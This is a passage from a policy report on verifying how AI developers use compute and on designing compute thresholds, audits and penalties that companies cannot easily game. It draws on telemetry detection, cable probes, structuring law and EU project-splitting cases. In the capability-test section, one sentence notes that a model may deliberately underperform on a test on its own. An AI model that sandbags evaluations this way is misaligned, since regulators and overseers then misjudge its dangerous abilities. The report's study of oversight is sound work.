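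*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as an open question whether records like these could reliably identify a workload. The UN's scientific advisory board (2025) included the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Researchers have since measured how well this works.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these readings reveals the model or its data. Across nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. When they disguised training in ways that were new to the program, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between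 43% and 87%.

If training is rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 workloads, of which 200 are training. The program caught 98.9% of training in the tests, so it would find about 198 of the 200. It would also flag about 300 of the other 9,800, so about three in five alarms would be false. The company could use the program to decide which customers to question, but not to accuse them.

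The readings also come from software on the machine. A customer who rents the chip may have no way to alter them, but a company that owns its data centre could. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their program distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried. Under the fourth it caught 48 to 88%, and adding a further test raised this to at least 98%. An auditor would need physical access to the hardware, and nobody yet knows how well the results apply to other chips.

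Kimpson's probe compares a chip's current with recordings of the work its owner has declared. Kimpson found that an innocent omission from those recordings is at least easy to notice. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle.

An auditor may be able to tell training from answering requests by monitoring the model's parameters in memory, because training has to update them repeatedly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this more promising than checking numerical precision, a simpler test that doesn't work because companies also train large models with low-precision numbers. In 2025, it estimated that a method for monitoring the parameters was less than three years away.

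Another approach is to make it hard to train models on chips that a company has declared for serving customers. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer requests. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that divides a data centre into small groups of chips and limits the traffic in and out of each group. The design also sends requests to the groups at random, so that they can't easily pass work to one another. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours under these restrictions as without them. However, the company used an AI model to generate the analysis behind that figure, and has not yet built or tested the design. The design is also less effective at preventing the training of models no larger than today's,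 which could still be a considerable advance if training methods had improved.

All of these techniques distinguish training from other computing, but enforcing a rule about purpose takes more than that. Safety researchers train models too, and much capability research isn't training. Researchers use finished models to write code, generate training data and produce the trial answers for reinforcement learning, and on a power meter this may look much like serving customers. A probe could therefore expose a training run that a company had filed under customer service, but not a coding agent that worked on the next model. To detect the agent's work, an auditor could compare the computing declared as customer service with the bills that real customers paid.

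### Work that is both safety and capability research

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to cause harm and more useful to customers. A difficult test of hacking skill shows a company how dangerous its model is and gives researchers a score to improve. Reasonable people can classify this work differently, and a company near its limit has a reason to prefer the classification that keeps it under.

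Dean and Larsen would count any workload that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Companies then couldn't use the most convenient excuse, a safety benefit, to move a project out of the restricted category. They accept that the definition isn't crisp and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the restricted category.

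But the rule could also discourage useful safety work. A safety project with a small side effect on capabilities has to compete for the same limited hours as research that does nothing for safety, and a company might well drop it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that accounting standards should leave fewer openings for gaming without penalising companies for reducing risk. A broad definition of capability work reduces the openings for gaming but risks penalising safety work.

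Lifland and colleagues propose that a company publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions, from the 25% of its compute set aside for safety. Auditors would check that it had done so, rather than judge whether the compute really went to safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, and outsiders would probably notice a flagrant case.

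Requiring publication is simpler to enforce, but some safety research is unsafe to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. That work would need an exception, and auditors would again have to judge its purpose. Publication also spreads any gains in capability to every other developer, which works against a policy meant to slow such gains.

Customer service can also fit two categories, because a company may answer a customer today and train a model on the conversation next year. Dean and Larsen's log records whether each request feeds into training, which is why their example shows the 2% separately. If a company later changed its decision about training on old conversations, it would have to correct the earlier entries.

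In close cases, the best evidence of purpose is again a plan written before the work began. An auditor can also look at what happened to the results, as OHRP did with the Michigan checklist. If a company uses the findings of a "safety" project to train its next model, it should have to explain why, though this doesn't prove the label was false.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

To judge a research project, an auditor has to learn what the researchers were trying to do, which is often what the company most wants to hide from its rivals. The customer entries can also include private conversations. If a customer has an agreement that the AI company will not keep their data, Dean and Larsen's log would contain the account, time, model and number of tokens, but no transcript. An auditor could check whether the tokens roughly account for the chip-hours but could not see what the work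 was about.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to collect evidence first and examine it later. The company gives the auditor a sealed commitment to its records, similar to the fingerprints Shavit proposed for training runs. The auditor later picks a random part of the records and examines it on equipment with no outside connection, under controls on what information can leave. The auditor never takes the full records away, and the company can't rewrite an entry after learning that the auditor has chosen it.

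Checking hashes of project descriptions protects secrets better than handing over the files, but a person still has to read the chosen projects to understand their purpose. A hash can show that nobody has changed a description since the company logged it, but not that the description was true.

### Who audits, and who pays

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, or replace a strict one the following year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for credible oversight of auditors, clear liability rules and rapid growth in the number of people able to do audits. It also proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers know what an audit can and cannot establish. Without them, "independently verified" could mean that someone inspected the raw logs or only read the company's summary.

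Outside evaluators often have limited resources and see little of how companies develop their models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI. Access may improve. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Evaluators inside a company can ask staff what a project is for, which they can't learn from a meter. But these commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to press an awkward question. The evaluator would be in a stronger position with a legal right to draw the sample, see the raw log and publish any disagreement.

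The work would also need about seven full-time auditors for each company, assuming each project takes two days to check (an invented figure). Thirty projects every two weeks comes to 780 a year, or 1,560 working days. The auditors' salaries would be very small compared with the cost of the chips, but each auditor would need to have no ties to the company or its rivals and to understand frontier research well enough to recognise a misleading description.

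## Which rules are harder to game?

Audits can expose a company that misreports its compute. They are less useful when a company has split or rearranged its work but kept accurate records, because the weakness is then in the rule. Legislators faced this problem in banking and environmental law long before AI. US law punishes people who split cash deposits to avoid a report, while EU environmental law counts related projects together.

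### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. They also have to add up a customer's cash transactions over a single day, so two deposits of $6,000 count as $12,000. But the count starts again the next business day, so someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday doesn't trigger this report.

In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions to evade the report. Before then, several appeals courts had not considered this a crime, according to *2033. Structuring*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors. The offence covers deposits made on different days or at different banks, which the daily total misses, but prosecutors have to prove that the customer meant to evade the report.

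The Supreme Court considered how much prosecutors had to prove in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994, reproduced by FindLaw). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in 1988. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and a casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went to nearby banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known it was illegal to split the purchases.

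The court sided with him by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", which the majority held to mean knowing that structuring was a crime. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". One of her examples was a person who received a large cash gift from an eccentric old woman and deposited it in small amounts, wanting to protect the woman's privacy and fearing that a report might attract burglars.

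The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress responded within the year by removing the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that a person split the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones and meant to avoid the report, but not that the person knew splitting was illegal.

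The government then used the law heavily against people whose money was legal, often through civil forfeiture, which lets it take property linked to an offence without convicting the owner. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, covers a sample of these cases. The money came from a legal source in 91% of the 278 investigations where auditors could identify the source. The owners included jewellers, restaurant owners and scrap metal dealers. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 of the legal-source cases.

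IRS agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owner only after seizing the money, in effect treating bunching as proof of intent. But a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash, for example, would have an innocent reason to make a long series of deposits just under the limit. Owners gave a reasonable explanation in 54 cases, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that agents had considered it. TIGTA says one reason is that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", which took less time than pursuing drug dealers or money launderers.

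In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014, which ended just before the change, to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The IRS later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. Money Laundering News (2017) describes a bill to limit seizures where there was no other crime, and Congress enacted a similar limit on the IRS in 2019.

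A law against structuring compute, or splitting it up to avoid oversight, could reach a developer that divides a training run between providers in a way the drafters didn't foresee. But it might also catch a developer that spreads a run over five sites because no single site has enough electricity, since the two patterns would look similar. A regulator would need planning documents to tell them apart, and should ask for an explanation before it imposes a penalty.

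### Adding related projects together

If a project could significantly harm the environment, EU law requires a study of its likely effects before authorities approve it. Governments can use size thresholds to decide which projects need a study. Ireland set them for converting wild land to intensive farming, planting forests and digging peat. According to The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment*, the European Commission complained that the thresholds were so high that they undermined the law. It also pointed out that the areas most in need of protection are often small.

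In September 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96), holding that developers must not be able to get round the law by splitting projects. According to a summary on the legal database InforMEA, the court reasoned that if a government ignores the cumulative effect of projects, "all projects of a certain type may escape" assessment even though together they do significant harm.

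Projects can escape a threshold without anyone intending it. Suppose the threshold is 50 hectares and ten owners each dig up 40 hectares of the same bog. The bog loses 400 hectares, even if none of the owners has heard of the threshold. An aggregation rule would help in this case, but an offence based on intent would not.

Ireland lowered its thresholds for forests and peat in 2001, according to Land Portal. But a lower threshold does not mean that separate plots are counted together, so ten owners could still avoid it by digging slightly smaller plots. The dispute over peat has also continued, and in June 2026 the European Commission decided to take Ireland back to court (*Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, 2026).

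Courts have had to work out when two projects are really one. In 2004 the Court of Justice refused to let Spain treat a 13-kilometre stretch of track as a small project, because it belonged to a railway line of about 250 kilometres. Otherwise a government could exempt any long railway by approving it in short sections. In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), an English court applying rules based on the EU directive listed four things to consider:

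1. whether the same person owns or promotes both sites
2. whether the authority considers the applications at the same time
3. whether one part could not function without the other
4. whether each would go ahead on its own merits

No single answer is decisive. If the list were applied to AI, two sister companies would probably count as one developer if one of them trains a base model mainly so that the other can finish it. Moonshot and Cursor would probably count as separate developers, because they have different owners and Moonshot released Kimi for its own reasons. Rules that add up all the compute behind a model reach a similar result, but the list is better for deciding which company should have to comply.

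### A lower or moving compute line

The best trigger for an AI law depends partly on which mistakes legislators most want to avoid. The table applies four possible triggers to four invented developers. The last column assumes the tests are honest and accurate.

| Developer | Seriously dangerous? | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Spends over $1 billion a year on AI | Fails a capability test |
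|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with an efficient model: 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, $5 billion | Yes | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with a distilled model: 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, $80 million | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Small company with an ordinary chatbot: 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, $150 million | No | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Retailer with many shopping assistants: 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, $1.2 billion | No | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

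Lowering California's compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Anthropic has proposed for large developers, would cover efficient models like the one in the first row. It would also cover the harmless chatbot unless the law included a revenue test.

A lower line can also make avoidance more attractive. In the earlier invented example, a tenfold cut in compute cost a developer $100 million, complying cost $20 million, and it paid to shrink any run planned at up to 1.6 times the threshold. Runs near a lower line are cheaper, so a developer has less to lose by cutting them. If a tenfold cut there costs only $40 million and the duties still cost $20 million, the limit becomes:

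10<sup>20/40</sup> ≈ 3.2

Developers would then shrink runs planned at up to 3.2 times the threshold. To bring that figure back down to 1.6 times, the duties would have to cost no more than $8 million. A legislature that lowers the threshold should therefore consider lighter duties for models just above it.

Regular revision is meant to keep a threshold from going out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any threshold come with a way to update it. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. A California State Assembly analysis describes the department's role as offering guidance. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust some definitions, but legislators removed that power.

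Even a compute threshold revised every year would become somewhat outdated between revisions. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.5 in a year. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall at that rate, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models might have to rise, because the largest runs keep growing. Legislators need to choose between these aims before they ask anyone to revise the threshold.

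Companies could respond to a changing threshold by lobbying over each revision or, if the law exempts existing models, by training a model shortly before the threshold drops. Developers with long projects would also have trouble planning, because a run that is exempt when they reserve the chips might be regulated by the time it finishes.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating each large developer as a whole. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

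They argue that many serious risks don't come from one model's features. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a very capable model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows a lot. A rule applied to each model separately could miss all of these risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. US law regulates banks largely as institutions. It regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

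A company-wide rule also removes some of the disputes about what counts. Under SB 53, a developer may have reason to claim that an update is not a new model, or that a release took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A law that covers the whole company can require regular reports on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the company's systems, whether or not an update counts as a new model.

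The spending test would cover the start-up described earlier, which spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $20 million and so escapes California's heavier duties. It would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier, and write that they have no very good answer to that.

The obvious way to avoid a spending test is to divide the spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this in other fields. Banking law, for example, treats companies under common control as one, and labour law can treat related firms as a single employer. They also expect avoidance to be easy to spot because only five to ten US firms work at the frontier. This is a good answer to splitting but a weaker one to relabelling. Their definition of AI research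 depends on its "express or foreseeable aim", so a company near the limit could record some research as product engineering. It could also have a partner buy the chips.

Legislators can combine tests with "and" or "or", and the choice greatly affects how much it costs a company to escape the law. Suppose a company would have to spend $30 million to get below a compute line and $80 million to get below a spending line (both figures are invented). If the law covers only companies above both lines, the company can escape for $30 million. If the law covers companies above either line, the company has to get below both, which costs $110 million. California uses "and" for its heavier duties, which spares more small firms but lets a company escape those duties by getting below either line. Brookings reports that critics worry companies will stay just under the compute line or arrange their operations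 to keep revenue below $500 million.

### Capability tests and designation

A trigger based on tested ability comes closest to measuring the danger itself. It is the only trigger in the table that classifies all four developers correctly. But the developer may deliberately make the model underperform on the test, or the model may do so on its own.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on developers to investigate their own models, so a rule that discouraged them from doing so could cause harm. They add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts don't agree on which test results should cause alarm.

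Testing can also burden harmless developers, since nobody knows who is covered until everyone has run the tests. The usual solution is to test only models above a compute or spending threshold, though a threshold set too high would again miss the distilled model in the second row. In June 2025, California's expert group suggested combining test results with other factors, such as the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Counting users would catch a widely used model of modest ability, but a company that lets people download its model may not know how many use it.

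A regulator can also designate a model below the threshold for oversight, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The Commission can consider factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model, and a developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months.

This power gives companies less reason to stop just below a threshold, because a distilled or expanded model can still be designated if it is capable enough. Companies might instead reveal less about their smaller models, publish only modest test results or challenge a designation in court. Designation works only if the regulator knows about the model and companies expect the regulator to act. The Commission has given low priority to the criteria for designation, which weakens that expectation.

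The main burden of designation is uncertainty, because a developer can calculate its compute in advance but can't predict what an official will think of the finished model. If a regulator gives no reasons, developers can't tell how to comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A fair power of designation needs published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

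### Penalties, records and whistleblowers

Any trigger is easy to avoid if the expected penalty for lying about it is small. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. Suppose that avoiding the duties saves a company $20 million and it has a one in four chance of getting caught. The expected loss from a single $1 million penalty is $250,000. Penalties would have to total more than $80 million to outweigh the saving, which would take more than 80 violations.

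The EU's maximum penalty of 3% of worldwide turnover is a better deterrent for a large company, since it comes to €300 million on a turnover of €10 billion. But heavy penalties can also frighten honest people into over-reporting, as may happen under the 2026 biosafety policy. Reserving the heaviest penalties for deliberate falsehood and sparing companies that recorded a reasonable judgement helps avoid this.

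A law could require any developer planning a training run above half the compute threshold to write and sign a short note before the run starts, so that there is a record from the time. The developer would give the expected compute, list anything left out of the count and explain why. The note would take so little work that few companies would shrink a run to avoid it, and regulators would have figures they now lack on runs just below the threshold.

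Companies facing an unclear rule could ask for a ruling in advance. The IRS does this through private letter rulings, which generally bind the agency only if the taxpayer has described the facts accurately. An AI developer could ask whether generating a particular batch of synthetic data counts toward its compute total before paying to generate it. Some companies would submit several versions of a plan to find the cheapest one that avoids oversight, but the regulator would at least see them doing it. The regulator could publish the rulings without company names, so that competitors got the same answer and legislators could see which gaps companies were exploring.

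Staff often know things that don't appear in any outside record, such as why a company divided a run. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks or violations, and lets them sue over retaliation, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps the computing records might not qualify, even though they could be the first to notice a false count.

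### Who chooses the auditor

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to meet some deadlines about a year early. The laws don't require AI companies to be audited.

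They also let companies choose their auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, acknowledged that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports.

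An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this pressure matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

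### California's November proposals

California may now go further. In November, its governor released recommendations for the state to set minimum safety standards and require independent checks throughout a model's training and use. According to CalMatters, the state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. The advisers also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. They would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help when a company has moved work to a supplier.

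Auditors would give the state their unredacted findings. Wiblin adds that companies would have to prove they were complying, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing further models. This would help a great deal when records are doubtful, because a company that couldn't support its figures would no longer be presumed to be complying.

The proposals would also give developers more reason to stay below the existing threshold. If complying cost $60 million instead of $20 million in the first invented example, developers would shrink runs planned at up to four times the threshold, rather than up to 1.6 times. It is therefore important to decide who is covered before adding duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published the same month, lists the decision about who is covered among the early choices that will shape California's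 approach for years. It also recommends that the state strengthen the field of independent evaluation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

Another proposal would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their compute, and would let the state cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin warns that the law must define this research so that companies can't relabel it. Companies could also meet the cap without slowing the research, by buying more compute for other uses. If the cap were 20%, a company using 30 of its 100 units of compute for automated research could buy another 50 units to serve customers, and the same 30 units would then be exactly 20% of the total. A cap on the absolute amount would prevent this, though it would need regular updating as chips and methods improved.

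None of this is binding. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgent measure could start at once but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has welcomed the plans for standards, outside checks, incident reports and emergency shutdowns but, according to Wiblin, did not mention the cap.

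### Bright lines and flexible standards

Lawyers call a precise threshold a bright line. A standard is a more general test that someone has to apply to each case, such as whether a model poses a serious risk.

The best argument for a bright line is that people can know their duties before they act, and a regulator with a small staff can check compliance afterwards. Officials also have less room to favour one company or punish another. A clear rule is especially important when penalties are severe. The judges who freed Ratzlaf thought courts should resolve any doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

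Nobody can design a product to sit 1% below a flexible standard, and such a standard can cover a training method that didn't exist when legislators wrote the law. It may also suit frontier AI because so few companies develop it. A regulator could reasonably study five to ten developers in detail, whereas judging tens of thousands of research grants one by one would be impractical.

People can also game a standard, by arguing about what it means rather than manipulating a measurement. For example, under the old US rules on dangerous pathogens, the institute funding the research was the first to interpret "reasonably anticipated". A vague rule applied by an interested party can be easier to escape than a crude numerical threshold, so a standard needs an independent person to apply it.

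Legislators can use a bright line to define who is certainly covered and a standard to bring in cases that fall below it. The EU's threshold and power of designation work this way in principle. To keep this fair, the regulator could apply the standard only to future conduct, so that a developer who relied on the line would take on new duties but not be penalized for past conduct. A company that lied about its figures or split a project to stay below the line would not get that protection.

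In the United States, Congress would have to grant such a power clearly. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, and they expect agencies to have explicit authority from Congress for major decisions. Bullock and colleagues (2024) discuss both changes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A federal agency that stretched a fixed compute threshold to cover a dangerous model below it would probably lose in court.
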